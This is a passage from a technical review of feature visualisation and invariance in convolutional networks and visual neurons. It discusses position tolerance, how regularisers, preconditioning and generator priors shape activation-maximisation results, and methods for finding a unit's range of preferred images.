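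This makes the claim "it detects shape S" more plausible for deep units, but their high scores come from shapes that activate them only weakly. For the ten units in each layer that best fitted the curved-outline model, Pospisil and colleagues compared the strongest response to a photograph with the strongest response to a shape. Photographs produced about twice the response in the second to fourth convolutional layers, four to five times in the first two fully connected layers, and more than eight times in the last layer. Deep units' preferences among photographs could depend more on position.

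For comparison, the researchers calculated the same score for 39 V4 neurons, all of which preferred shapes with a convex projection. Only AlexNet's four deepest layers, from the fifth convolutional layer on, had median scores close to or above the neurons' median. The neuron data came from El-Shamayleh and Pasupathy. Their paper, *Contour Curvature As an Invariant Code for Objects in Visual Area V4*, tested the neurons with at most 56 shapes in three to five positions, and the shifts covered only about 30% of the receptive field. This is a milder test than moving 362 shapes in small steps through all the positions where they fit.

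Nandy, Sharpee and colleagues (2013), in *The Fine Structure of Shape Tuning in Area V4*, had used a finer test and found much less tolerance for changes in position. They flashed straight and curved lines at 25 locations in the receptive fields of 93 V4 neurons. Neurons that preferred straight or slightly curved lines kept that preference across the field, while neurons that preferred strongly curved lines often preferred them in a different orientation at other locations. Nearly all earlier tests had compared only a neuron's most and least preferred shapes. The most preferred shape still evoked a stronger response than the least preferred one at every location, even in neurons whose preferences among the other shapes had changed.

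El-Shamayleh and Pasupathy attribute the disagreement to timing. Nandy and colleagues showed the lines in rapid succession, each for only 16 milliseconds, so the animal may have seen a changing texture instead of separate objects. A neuron that prefers a whole circle might respond to differently oriented lines at different points on the circle and so seem to change its preference with position. The biological benchmark is therefore uncertain, and matching it does not show that a unit in AlexNet detects a shape wherever it appears.

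Pospisil and colleagues repeated the test on AlexNet with random weights, which has the same convolutions and pooling as the trained network. Its scores were much lower, and very few units in its fully connected layers reached the trained network's median, so architecture alone did not produce the tolerance. *Invariance of object detection in untrained deep neural networks*, however, describes units in an untrained network that respond selectively to an object over a range of viewing angles. Although this result concerns viewpoint, not position, it is a reason to measure the untrained baseline instead of assuming it is zero.

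### Measuring tolerance to a known transformation

An earlier approach tests whether a unit keeps responding when its preferred input changes in a known way. *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks* (Goodfellow, Le and colleagues, 2009) counts a unit as firing when its activation exceeds a threshold, set for each unit so that about 1% of random inputs make it fire. This share is the global firing rate, *G*. The paper then applies small transformations to the inputs that activate the unit most. The share of transformed inputs that still make the unit fire is the local firing rate, *L*. The invariance score is *S* = *L*/*G*. With *G* at 1%, the highest possible score is 100, and a score of 20 means that the unit fires for about a fifth of the transformed inputs. Dividing by *G* stops a unit from scoring well simply because it is always active.

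They used striped patterns (gratings), which they shifted or rotated by formula, and video of natural scenes at 60 frames per second. The video contained shifts, rotations in the plane of the image, or changes of viewing angle. The transformed versions of a video patch were the same patch up to five frames earlier or later.

The results depended on the type of network. Stacked autoencoders, which learn one layer at a time by reconstructing their input, became only slightly more invariant with depth, gaining tolerance to rotation but losing a little tolerance to shifts. Goodfellow and colleagues also tested a convolutional network with pooling, trained without labels. From its first layer to its second, the score rose from 68.7 to 95.3 for shifted gratings and from 15.2 to 23.0 for shifts in natural video. The low video scores show that a unit can respond almost equally to simple stripes in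 any position and still stop firing when a real scene moves.

This score can miss the problem with Conv2-113. In the four-shape example, suppose the unit fires at any response above 5. Its preferred shape at the centre, A, produces a response of 9 there and 6 on the left, so the unit fires in both places and passes the test. But C produces a stronger response than A on the left and does not make the unit fire at the centre. The test misses this because it follows one preferred input through its transformations without comparing it with other inputs at each step. Pospisil and colleagues note that two later studies applied the 2009 score to networks similar to AlexNet. One found a weak and uneven increase with depth, and the other found no trend. Pospisil and colleagues' own score rose steadily with depth, but it measures whether preferences are stable, so the results do not necessarily conflict.

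### Does such a unit detect a shape?

If a unit detects shape S, it should respond more to S than to other shapes everywhere in its receptive field, or at least everywhere it responds strongly. Conv2-113 fails this test. A researcher who placed all the shapes at the centre would have had good statistical support for calling it an upper-left corner detector, but that description would not have helped predict its preferences 13 pixels away.

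Photographs suggest that Conv2-113 is better described as responding to lines at a particular orientation. The image patches that activated it most contained such lines, and the patches that suppressed it most contained texture running roughly at right angles to them. At the centre of the receptive field, a shape with long edges meeting in a point at the upper left puts an edge along the preferred line. When the shapes move, other parts of their outlines fall on the same spot, so different shapes activate the unit most. Pospisil and colleagues conclude that units like this respond to a matching pattern whatever its position relative to an object.

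A defender of the preferred pattern can use this to reply that the feature is the whole template, including its place in the field. This is exactly right for a first-layer unit, whose template is a rescaled copy of its weights, and plausible for some deeper units. Cadena and colleagues describe a unit in VGG-19 that responds to a circular pattern only in the lower half of its field, but tolerates changes in the circle's colour and size. A picture of the entire field would correctly show the pattern's position.

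Some tasks also require position to be part of the feature. Agrawal and Dehaene (2024), in *Cracking the neural code for word recognition in convolutional neural networks*, trained a network to recognise written words, so it had to distinguish FORM from FROM. They tested its word-selective units with strings that contained one preferred letter among non-preferred ones, and varied both the letter's place in the string and the string's place in the image. Units that responded to a letter at a fixed place in the image made up all of the word-selective units in the first layer, 21% in the fourth, and 3% in the layer after that, which pools over positions. In this last layer, 83% responded to a letter at a certain place in the word, such as the first or last, wherever the word was in the image. Others responded to their letter anywhere, and only for these would "detects the letter R" be a complete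 description.

Including the place makes the description of a unit more complex. If a unit's preferences are the same everywhere, its response is a shape preference multiplied by a position profile. For 362 shapes at the ten positions where they all fit inside a second-layer field, that takes 362 + 10 = 372 numbers. If the preferences change with position, a full table needs 3,620. A template can be much shorter than the table, but only if the responses at other positions follow from it. They do in the first layer, but in deeper layers the effective weights change with the image, so the template determines the response to only one input in one place. For a unit that really is tolerant of changes in position, specifying the place would also wrongly rule out positions where the unit responds just as well.

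The other drawback is that the feature would no longer match how people describe units. A researcher who says a unit "detects dog faces" usually means that the face can be anywhere in the receptive field. Descriptions easily leave out position, as in *Letting the neural code speak* (Lad, Franke and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used a language model to describe what activates each of 205 neurons in monkey V4, and generated new images from the descriptions. A network trained to imitate the neurons predicted that these images would drive 96% of them above the 95th percentile of their responses to natural images. But the researchers had first aligned each image with the neuron's preferred position, scale and orientation, so the descriptions didn't need to include where the pattern should be.

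## Does a new search find the same pattern?

Researchers can calculate a first-layer unit's preferred pattern with algebra, so they all get the same answer. For a deeper unit they have to search for the pattern, and a second search with a new starting image or slightly different settings may find a different one. In most published tests, new searches produce the same kind of picture with different details. Changing the settings can alter the picture more than changing the starting image.

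### Why the result depends on the path

Gradient ascent uses only the slope at the current image, so it climbs whichever hill it is on and stops at the top, even if a higher hill stands nearby. The starting points that lead to a given peak form that peak's basin of attraction. Take an image with only two pixels, *x* and *y*, and a unit whose activation is the larger of these two numbers:

1.0 − 0.02 × [(*x* − 4)² + (*y* − 2)²]

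0.9 − 0.02 × [*x*² + (*y* − 4)²]

The activation has peaks of 1.0 at (4, 2) and 0.9 at (0, 4). The two formulas are equal along the line *y* = 0.25 + 2*x*. The activation rises towards the higher peak below this line and towards the lower peak above it. Each step of the search moves the image by the gradient times the step size.

| Start | Scale of the *y* axis | Step size | Height of the peak reached |
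|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| (0, 0) | 3 | 1 | 0.9 |
| (0, 0) | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| (0, 0) | 2.5 | 5 | 0.9 |

With a scale of 3, the search adjusts *v* = *y*/3 instead of *y*. A change of 1 in *v* changes *y* by 3, so the slope along *v* is three times as steep and each move along *v* changes *y* by three times as much, which makes *y* change nine times as fast. Both searches start at (0, 0) on the same function. The ordinary search moves to (0.16, 0.08) and continues in a straight line to the higher peak. The rescaled search moves to (0.16, 0.72), above the dividing line, and climbs the lower hill.

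With a scale of 2.5, the outcome depends on the step size. Small steps follow a curve that stays just below the line, while a search with a step size of 5 jumps over it to (0.8, 2.5). The outcome also depends on when the search stops. In the table's top row, each step covers 4% of the remaining distance, so the activation is only 0.82 after ten steps. A researcher who stopped there and compared this run with a finished one on the lower hill would keep the wrong picture.

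Many searches also shift, rotate or resize the image at random before each step. The search therefore follows the slope at a slightly different image each time, and two runs from the same start diverge. A real image has about 150,000 pixel values instead of two, so the runs can differ in far more ways. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (2018), which describes ways of representing the image during a search, calls feature visualisation stochastic and notes that landmarks such as eyes appear in different places each time.

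### Restarting the search

The view that a new search finds the same pattern goes back to Erhan and colleagues. They tested two kinds of three-layer network that learn without labels, on 28 × 28 images of handwritten digits and 12 × 12 patches of natural images. For each unit, most of the nine random starts led to roughly the same pattern, and the final activations were close. This surprised them, since nothing guarantees that a third-layer unit's activation has only one peak. They also gave each pattern to all the other units, and most patterns strongly activated only the unit they came from.

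These networks were small and fully connected, with no shared weights and no pooling. In the same study, the search no longer converged to a single pattern when the patches were 20 × 20 pixels. The number of pixels cannot be the reason, because the search had worked on digit images with 784 pixels and these patches had only 400. Erhan and colleagues suspected that the method had worked because digits and tiny patches are simple, so their result is a weak guide to networks trained on large photographs.

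Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, ran four searches for each of several units in a convolutional network. They describe the differences between the resulting pictures as "a mix of geometric and style transformations". For one unit, the four pictures seem to show four variants of a vehicle's wheel. Mahendran and Vedaldi think such variation shows what the unit ignores, but it could also come from searches that got stuck at poor local maxima.

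They checked for this in a related task, inversion, which means searching for an image that produces the same activations in a layer as a given photograph. They ran 24 searches for each of 24 photographs. Except under the strongest regularisation, the error had a standard deviation between runs of about 0.02 or less, so the different images were almost equally good solutions. They did not report this check for the pictures of single units.

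Xiao and Kreiman (2019), in *Gradient-free activation maximization for identifying effective stimuli*, compared the activations their search reached from different random starts. They designed the method for living neurons, whose gradients nobody can calculate. It repeatedly shows a set of images to a unit and makes new ones from those that activate it most. They tested it on units in convolutional networks, with ten random starts. The final activation varied between starts with a standard deviation below 10% of its value. The images differed pixel by pixel but had similar colours and general shapes.

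Xiao and Kreiman started some searches from the 20 ImageNet photographs that activated a unit most and others from the 20 that activated it least. In the second convolutional layer, the starting photographs made no difference, but in later layers, starting from the most activating ones led to somewhat higher final activations. Searches in deep layers therefore often did not reach the highest possible activation within the limit of 10,000 images per search.

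These tests used between four and ten starts, so all the runs could agree and still miss the same peak. *Building a Telescope to Look Into High-Dimensional Image Spaces* (2018) points out that earlier work on activation maximisation had found only a handful of peaks and had not mapped their basins.

### Five restarts on a model of the brain

A recent test that repeated the search from different random starts used a model of the human brain, so it offers only an analogy for convolutional units. The model, TRIBE v2, predicts brain-scan responses from the activations of a vision transformer trained on video. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) searched for images that maximise the predicted response of seven brain regions, with five random starts for each. They measured each region's response as the average over 38 to 523 points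 on the brain's surface, minus the average for the rest of the brain.

Runs for the same region gave the same kind of pattern, but its geometry varied. All five runs for a motion-sensitive region gave streaks, and the runs for a face-selective region gave eyes, noses and jaws in different arrangements. The most consistent pictures were fields of parallel lines, from a region that responds to scenes. These pictures are still hard to interpret, and Bladon and Bent declined to say that the lines depict scenes.

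The grid of five pictures is weaker evidence for faces than it appears, because Bladon and Bent replaced one picture with the clearest face their method had ever produced. They disclose this and recommend choosing representative pictures by inspection, since the run with the highest activation did not clearly produce the most face-like picture. But a picture chosen because it resembles a face is not evidence that the region prefers faces. It also doesn't meet the definition of a preferred pattern, which depends on activation alone.

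Even runs with identical random seeds diverged, because the graphics processor's low-precision arithmetic does not repeat exactly. The order of the search also affected the outcome. When an early version of the method fixed the coarse structure first and added finer detail in stages, the predicted response in the face region rose from 3.6 to 13.3 times the average of the other six regions.

### The 2017 recipe and preconditioning

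Most current searches borrow from the method in *Feature Visualization*. Its pictures of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, took 2,560 steps each. Before every step, the program padded the image by 16 pixels, shifted it by up to 16 pixels, resized it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees, shifted it again by up to 8 pixels, and cropped off the padding.

Without such measures, the search produces fine-grained noise that activates the unit strongly but doesn't look like anything in a photograph. This is partly because strides and pooling create a checkerboard pattern in the gradient, which the search copies into the image.

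The recipe also changes the coordinates of the search. Any image is a sum of waves, from broad ones for the overall layout to narrow ones for fine detail, and in photographs the broad waves are much stronger. The recipe adjusts the strengths of these waves instead of the pixels, and it rescales the strengths so that every wave has the same typical size. One step then changes the broad waves more than the narrow ones, just as rescaling the *y* axis sped up the search in one direction. The recipe treats colours similarly, because the red, green and blue values of a pixel tend to rise and fall together.

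Mathematicians call such a change of coordinates preconditioning. It leaves every peak where it was but stretches and shrinks the basins, so the same starting image can lead to a different peak. Olah and his co-authors could not tell whether their preconditioner only speeds up the search or also steers it towards certain pictures. The activation kept improving as they multiplied the number of steps, which suggests that the ordinary search is simply slow. But the preconditioner reduced fine-grained patterns even with every other regulariser switched off.

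Both effects probably occur, so a published picture depends on the coordinates and the number of steps. Papers still differ in their choice of coordinates. Zhu and Cangelosi search over waves, which they note may alter the basins. *SALVE* (2025), a method for editing a network's behaviour through learned directions in its activations, adjusts pixels directly. It combines random shifts, rotations and rescaling with penalties on large pixel values and on differences between neighbouring pixels.

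### How a regulariser changes the answer

Preconditioning can only select among existing peaks, but a regulariser can move them. This happens even for a linear unit, which has no other peaks to fall into. Suppose that the activation is *w* · *x*, and that the search subtracts a penalty on each component of the image:

maximise *w* · *x* − ½ *x*ᵀΛ*x*.

Here Λ is a diagonal matrix, so the second term is half the sum of each squared component times its own penalty. At the maximum, the gradient is zero:

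*w* − Λ*x* = 0, which gives *x*\* = Λ⁻¹*w*.

Each component of the picture is the corresponding weight divided by its penalty. With *w* = (3, 3) and penalties of 1 and 9, the picture is (3, 0.33). The unit is equally sensitive to both components, yet one appears nine times as strongly as the other. The activation of this picture is 3 × 3 + 3 × 0.33 = 10, while an image of the same norm that points along *w* would reach 12.8. The picture is a rescaled copy of *w*, as it is with a fixed norm, only when the penalties are equal.

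The penalised function has a single peak, so every run ends at (3, 0.33) wherever it starts, and restarts cannot reveal the distortion. The gradient of the plain activation can reveal it. At the end of the search, this gradient equals Λ*x*\*, here (3, 3), so the activation would still rise equally fast along both components. The same equation holds at a peak of the penalised activation for a deep unit, but there the gradient describes the unit's sensitivity only near that image. A researcher can display the gradient beside the picture to show what the penalty has suppressed.

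Common regularisers behave much like this example. *Feature Visualization* explains that blurring the image at every step is equivalent to penalising each wave according to its width. The two components above could be a broad wave and a narrow one, with the heavier penalty on the narrow one. Such a penalty suppresses noise, but also sharp edges, which many units respond to.

Random transformations change the objective differently, because the search now maximises the average activation over all the shifted or rotated copies of an image. If a narrow peak has an activation of 1.0 that falls to 0.2 when the image moves by one pixel either way, and a broad peak has 0.9 that falls to 0.8, then the averages over the three positions are 0.47 and 0.83, so the search favours the broad peak. This is sensible if the network rarely encounters the exact alignment that the narrow peak requires, but the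 picture still no longer shows the input that activates the unit most.

Researchers have often judged regularisers by how clear the pictures look. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) introduced several new ones because earlier versions of the method produced less recognisable images. Mahendran and Vedaldi asked 13 people to choose the more understandable of two inverted images. At least a little regularisation always helped, and strong regularisation helped most for very deep layers.

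An article by the research group Explainable Intelligent Systems argues that this makes feature visualisation exploratory. Researchers adjust the procedure until the pictures make sense to them, so clear pictures cannot test whether units have features that people can understand. The article compares this with psychologists who try several analyses until one gives a significant result, and it recommends the same remedy, which is to fix the procedure in advance. The pictures can still suggest hypotheses, and the objection does not apply to comparisons between units under one fixed procedure, such as Bladon and Bent's across seven regions.

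### Learned priors

A stronger regulariser is a second network that has learned what images look like. Most commonly, this network is a generator that turns a list of numbers into an image, and the search adjusts the numbers. The results look much more like photographs, but *Feature Visualization* warns that it may be unclear which parts come from the network under study and which from the generator. Bladon and Bent avoided generators because a face-shaped result might reflect what the generator had learned about faces.

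Xiao and Kreiman tested how much the choice of prior matters by repeating their searches with eight generators from one family and with plain pixels. Generators trained on the activations of higher layers mostly reached similar activations, which were higher than those reached by generators trained on early layers. Plain pixels did poorly for units in most layers, but they matched the generators for units in the second convolutional layer. Several priors can therefore work equally well, but all eight generators learned from ImageNet photographs and the same network, so the comparison would not reveal any bias they share.

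In *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, the researchers varied the prior by running two searches side by side for each recording site in a monkey's visual cortex, one with the generator BigGAN and one with DeePSim. They mixed the images from both searches at random, so that changes in the animal's attention or in the recording would affect both equally. Comparing the two searches can show whether a site's preference stays the same when the generator changes.

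A milder alternative, MACO, keeps the strengths of the waves fixed at values typical of natural images and, as Zhu and Cangelosi describe, optimises only their alignment. The alignment determines where edges and shapes fall. The natural balance of coarse and fine detail in the pictures therefore comes from the fixed strengths and is not evidence about the unit.

### Sampling instead of maximising

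Researchers often call the regulariser an image prior, as *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters* does in stating the objective. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, take the term literally. If a search maximises *s*(*x*) − λ*R*(*x*), where *s* is the activation, *R* the regulariser and λ its strength, then its result is also the most probable image under a distribution proportional to

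exp(*s*(*x*) − λ*R*(*x*)).

The factor exp(−λ*R*(*x*)) acts as a prior, which describes how likely each image is before the unit is considered. Using a smoothness penalty, for example, amounts to assuming that smooth images are common, so the resulting picture reflects both that assumption and the unit's preferences.

They also object to showing the most probable image at all, because in high dimensions it can be very unlike a typical one. For example, suppose each of the 150,528 values in a 224 × 224 colour image is independent random noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The most probable image is blank, with every value equal to 0, but almost every image drawn from this distribution has a norm close to √150,528, or about 388.

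Their alternative starts from the distribution of natural images, *p*(*x*), and changes it as little as possible while requiring a certain average activation. The solution is

*q*(*x*) = *p*(*x*) exp(β*s*(*x*)) / *Z*,

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1 and β grows with the required activation. Suppose that 10% of natural images contain pattern A, with an activation of 2, that 1% contain pattern B, with an activation of 3, and that the rest have an activation of 0.

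| β | Share with pattern A | Share with pattern B | Share with neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1% | 89% |
| 1 | 40% | 11% | 49% |
| 2 | 53% | 39% | 9% |
| 3 | 33% | 66% | 1% |

A search for the maximum would find only B. Sampling finds both, in proportions that depend on β. A new sampling run should not give the same picture, because the spread of the samples is part of the explanation. Sampling never produces an image with zero natural probability, however strongly that image activates the unit.

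Zhou, Luo and colleagues drew the samples with a diffusion model, which turns noise into an image in many small steps, and nudged each step toward higher activation. They tested this on a convolutional version of DINOv3, using directions learned from one layer's activations instead of single units. They compared it with MACO and with DiffExplainer, which searches for a text prompt whose generated images activate the target. The three methods were tuned to reach similar activations. For 100 random directions, four people scored how clear the shared meaning was in each set of images, on a scale from 1 to 4. The averages were 2.9 for sampling, 1.9 for MACO and 2.0 for DiffExplainer.

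These scores measure how clear the images are, which gives an advantage to a generator that makes realistic images, whether or not they show the right thing. The raters' written descriptions also agreed slightly more for sampling than for DiffExplainer (a variance of 0.25 against 0.26). Zhou, Luo and colleagues acknowledge that a natural-image prior may favour plausible pictures and miss unnatural patterns that the network uses. Sampling therefore replaces a crude prior with a better one, but the result still depends on the prior.

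### Telling the differences apart

When two runs produce different pictures, the differences may be details that don't affect the unit's activation, different patterns that activate it, or artefacts of the search. It helps to first compare how strongly each picture activates the unit without penalties or random transformations. If one activation is much lower, that run may have stopped early or reached a low local maximum. Continuing it with smaller steps shows which happened, because the activation will keep rising if the run was unfinished.

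If the activations are similar, the next test is whether a path of images leads from one picture to the other without a large drop in activation. Suppose a unit responds to stripes of a certain width wherever they lie. Two runs may produce stripes that are half a cycle apart, with dark bars in one picture where the other has bright ones. Sliding the stripes gradually turns one picture into the other at full activation, so the difference doesn't matter. The unit with two edges, however, responds to a bright-to-dark edge and, 10% less strongly, to its negative. Any gradual change from one edge to the other must pass through an image for which *w* · *x* = 0 and the activation is zero, so the two edges are separate facets.

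If we blended the two striped pictures pixel by pixel, the halfway image would be uniform grey, the unit's activation would drop, and we would wrongly conclude that the stripes were two facets. A better path blends the numbers fed into an image generator, because the halfway outputs still look like images. Even then, a drop along one path does not prove that there is a drop along every path.

Wang and Ponce (2022), in *On the Level Sets and Invariance of Neural Tuning Landscapes*, searched for paths more thoroughly. They studied 60 units in each of six layers of a ResNet-50 trained to resist small adversarial changes to its input, and ran 792,000 searches with an image generator. The searches moved as far from the peak image as possible while holding the activation at a fixed level, such as half the maximum. One set started at the peak and another started at random points. If a ridge joined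 all the images with that activation, both sets should reach equally far.

Searches from random starts reached farther than searches from a peak in every layer. They reached on average 1.5 and 1.6 times as far in two middle layers, and the ratio was higher in deeper layers. Wang and Ponce conclude that units generally have several separate peaks, and that ridges connect the peaks of middle-layer units better than those of deep units. Their conclusion relies on the assumption that a search starting at a peak can explore everything connected to it. If such searches sometimes get stuck, some peaks that seem separate are actually connected. Still, the trend suggests that differences between runs are more likely to be harmless in middle layers than in deep ones.

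Artefacts can have high activations and appear in every run, so they need another test. Bladon and Bent's colour and greyscale pictures for the face region reached nearly the same predicted response, 0.343 and 0.339, but the colour version had an overlay of fine texture, which they attribute to the search exploiting its extra freedom. In such cases a researcher can change the regulariser, the coordinates or the generator and see which parts of the picture return. *Interpretation of ResNet by Visualization of Preferred Stimulus in Receptive Fields* (2020) shows the need for this test, because its pictures of whole channels in ResNet-34 look good but vary with the experimental conditions.

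*Feature Visualization* reports that eyes can appear in a picture merely because the search rewards pictures for differing from one another. Painting over the eyes and measuring the activation again is a more direct test than running a new search. A large drop shows that the eyes help to activate the unit, at least in that picture, and an unchanged activation shows that they do not. Making the same edit to a photograph that contains eyes tests whether the effect also holds for the images the network was trained to handle.

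## Can one unit have many preferred patterns?

A unit can respond almost equally to a wide range of images even if every search for its preferred pattern ends in the same picture, so finding the same picture each time doesn't show that the unit has only one preferred pattern. Neuroscientists have known of cells like this since the 1960s.

### The complex cell

*Learning receptive field properties of complex cells in V1* describes two types of cell that Hubel and Wiesel found in the cat's primary visual cortex. A simple cell has separate light and dark regions in its receptive field and responds to stripes only if the bright and dark bands fall on the matching regions. A complex cell also prefers stripes of one orientation but responds strongly almost wherever the bands fall. The position of the bands within one cycle of the stripes is their phase. Shifting the stripes by half a cycle swaps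 bright and dark and changes the phase by 180 degrees.

The energy model, the standard model of a complex cell, uses two striped filters with phases 90 degrees apart. It multiplies each filter with the image, squares the two results and adds them. For a patch of matching stripes with phase φ, the results are proportional to cos φ and sin φ, so the response is proportional to cos²φ + sin²φ, which equals 1 at every phase. Searches from random starts stop at random phases, and a few runs are enough to show that phase makes no difference.

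Hubel and Wiesel's own model adds up many simple cells with different preferred phases. Small differences between these cells make the total slightly uneven. Suppose that the response is

*a*(φ) = 0.9 + 0.1 cos φ.

This cell's activation never drops below 80% of its maximum, but it peaks only at φ = 0. The activation rises towards that peak from every phase except exactly 180 degrees, so practically every search produces the same picture. A simple cell with activation cos φ also peaks at φ = 0 and produces the same picture, although its activation is zero or negative for half of all phases.

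Cadena and colleagues simulated a complex cell of this uneven kind, and four of their six searches ended at the single best image. A researcher who trusted that agreement would have missed the cell's most important property. The same doubt applies to the matching results Erhan and colleagues got from nine starts, because agreement shows that one peak dominates the search but not how quickly activation falls away from it.

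### Searching for several images at once

To find out what a unit tolerates, Cadena and colleagues optimised a batch of images together. Starting from noise, the search maximises

Σ *a*(*x*ᵢ) + α Σ log *P*(*x*ᵢ) + λ min *d*(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ).

The first term sums the unit's activations over all the images in the batch. The second is an image prior, in which *P*(*x*) is the probability of an image according to PixelCNN++, a model trained on small photographs. The third is the distance between the two most similar images in the batch, so the search can increase it only by making those two less similar. Cadena and colleagues measured distance by how much the two images' activations differ in the layer before the unit's own, and they kept the norm of every image fixed.

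They used the smallest distance because a high average distance does not guarantee that the images cover everything the unit tolerates. For example, we can compare two batches of four striped patches, measuring the distance between two patches by the difference in their phases.

| Phases of the four images | Average difference | Smallest difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0°, 0°, 180°, 180° | 120° | 0° |
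| 0°, 90°, 180°, 270° | 120° | 90° |

The first batch contains only two different images, but its average difference is as high as the second batch's. Only the smallest difference favours the second batch, which covers all the phases.

The weight λ sets how much activation the search gives up for variety. Cadena and colleagues ran the search with values of λ from 0.02 to 20.48, doubling λ each time. For each unit, they kept the largest value at which the average activation stayed above 80% of the maximum for the simulated complex cell and 90% for units in real networks.

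The threshold distinguishes the two cells in the example. If a batch of four images may average 10% below the maximum activation, the complex cell's images can lie 90 degrees apart in phase, because their activations of 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 average 0.9. The simple cell's images can lie only about 23 degrees apart before their average falls below 0.9. On the simulated complex cell, the method spread its images evenly over all phases.

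### Textures, shapes and two networks

In VGG-19, the same method found far more variety than ordinary restarts had. For the 256 channels of one layer in the network's third block, Cadena and colleagues increased the smallest distance between images in a batch by a factor of 2 to 100 while keeping over 90% of the activation. The baseline is the distance between the two most similar images from a search without the diversity term, which is close to zero if two images end up nearly the same. The higher factors may therefore partly reflect how similar the images from the ordinary searches were.

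The control with random weights is easier to interpret. In this untrained copy of the network, measured the same way, the search gained much less variety for the same loss of activation. Convolution and pooling alone therefore do not explain the tolerance, and most of it must come from training.

The kind of tolerance varied from unit to unit. One unit responds to a dark grid on a brighter background of any colour. The spacing and colour of the grid lines matter, but their position and orientation do not. Cadena and colleagues call this unit a texture detector. They call the unit with the circle in the lower half of its field a shape detector, because the circle's position matters.

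They tested each kind of tolerance separately. For textures, they optimised an image twice as wide as the receptive field to maximise the average activation over all possible crops. If random crops activate the unit about as strongly as the images in its batch, the unit tolerates shifts. For shapes, they averaged pairs of images from the batch pixel by pixel, restored the norm and measured the activation again.

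Averaging sounds destructive, but for stripes it isn't, because

cos *u* + cos(*u* + φ) = 2 cos(φ/2) cos(*u* + φ/2).

The sum of two striped patterns with different phases is another striped pattern, with a phase halfway between theirs and lower contrast. Restoring the norm restores the contrast, unless the two phases are exactly opposite and the stripes cancel out. A unit that detects a corner through two complex cells, one for each edge, will therefore also respond to the average of two of its preferred corners. But averaging two grids with different orientations produces a tangle, and the activation drops. A complex cell would do well on both tests, but VGG-19 channels that did well on one usually did badly on the other.

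The early layers of ResNet-50 gave a different result, although the network was trained on the same photographs and classifies them about as accurately. Its units allowed less variety at 90% activation, and almost none had an optimal texture whose crops looked like the images in the batch. Averages of those images still activated the units strongly. Ordinary activation maximisation would not have revealed this difference, so a tolerance found in one network cannot be assumed in the other.

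The channel objective favours repetition, so its pictures look shift-tolerant whether or not any single unit is. They can also lose the shape a unit prefers. For example, one VGG-19 unit prefers a circular pattern at the top right of its receptive field, with rays pointing towards the bottom left, but the picture that maximises all crops at once shows slanted edges and no circle.

In all these cases the unit still has one feature, such as stripes of a certain width and orientation at any phase. But a single picture cannot show this, because every picture of stripes has a particular phase, and a viewer cannot tell from the picture whether that phase matters.

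Sometimes only part of the pattern can vary. Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, trained a convolutional network to predict the responses of neurons in mice. For each neuron they generated 20 images that were as different as possible, each with a predicted response of at least 85% of the maximum. When they showed these images to the same mice, the neurons responded on average at 75% of the level for their best image. Control images that were closer to the best image, pixel by pixel, produced weaker responses. Random distortions of the best image produced 55% of the response to the varied images, and natural image patches produced 63%. The neurons therefore tolerated specific changes, not just any small change.

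For many of these neurons, one part of the receptive field had to contain a fixed pattern, while the other could contain any piece of a certain texture. Images built on this rule produced 86% of the response to the varied images, while images that filled the whole field with texture produced 31%. A single preferred image for such a neuron would show both parts but not that only one of them is fixed.

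### Different in what respect?

A search for different images needs a measure of difference, and the choice of measure affects which images the search finds. Stretch-and-Squeeze, the method Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) present in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, focuses on this choice. It starts from a unit's preferred pattern and looks for images that are as far from it as possible at a chosen stage of the network (the stretch), while keeping the unit's activation as close as possible to its original level (the squeeze).

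The method has no λ to set. In each round, it generates 50 images and ranks first those that no other image beats. One image beats another if it is at least as good on both goals and better on one. The next round builds on the best 30%. The method needs no gradients, like the search that Xiao and Kreiman designed for living neurons.

Tausani and colleagues first applied it to 77 output units of a ResNet-50 trained to resist small adversarial changes. An output unit gives the score for one category, such as "cup". When they stretched the pixels themselves, the resulting images were on average 271 away from the preferred pattern. For comparison, an all-black and an all-white image are 388 apart. The activation fell by 34% on average, much more than the 10% that Cadena and colleagues allowed, but most of the images still activated their unit more strongly than 99.9% of natural photographs did.

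Stretching different stages produced different types of variation. Stretching the pixels mainly changed brightness and contrast, stretching a middle layer changed texture and colour, and stretching a deep layer changed the viewpoint or the number of objects. A simple classifier could tell the three sets of images apart with over 80% accuracy for the adversarially trained network and almost perfectly for a standard one. The same unit therefore tolerates several different sets of images. A researcher who measured only pixel distance would have reported that the cup unit ignores brightness and missed that it also tolerates a change of viewpoint. Repeating the search for a maximum covered less of this range than stretching did.

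The images also show that a unit's tolerance can differ from ours. Twenty-five people looked briefly at images of this kind and chose one of 12 categories for each. For the adversarially trained network, they recognised fewer images the deeper the stretched layer was. Some images therefore keep the unit for a category highly active even though people don't recognise the category in them. These images are mistakes by the network if the unit's feature is "cup", but they are part of the feature if it is whatever activates the unit, in which case "cup" is only an approximate label.

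Tausani and colleagues also tested 50 units in each of two hidden convolutional layers, where units have no training labels to indicate what they detect. In their examples, a small region stayed the same across the images while the rest varied, suggesting that the unit depends on that region. They judged this by eye, so it is weaker evidence than the measurements on output units.

### One category with several facets

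Phase and brightness vary smoothly, but other variation comes in distinct kinds. A unit that recognises grocery stores has to respond to shelves of fruit and to a shopfront seen from the car park. Researchers call these kinds of input the unit's facets. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, suspected that a single search mixes facets, for example by drawing pieces of a red pepper and a green pepper in different parts of the same image.

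They therefore searched separately for each facet, in a variant of AlexNet. For an output unit, they took the roughly 1,300 training photographs of its category and recorded the second-last layer's activations for each. They compressed these activations to two dimensions and used them to group the photographs into ten clusters. For each cluster, they averaged the 15 photographs nearest the centre and started the search from this blurry average. The ten resulting pictures for "bell pepper" include a single red pepper, a group of peppers, and green peppers on the plant.

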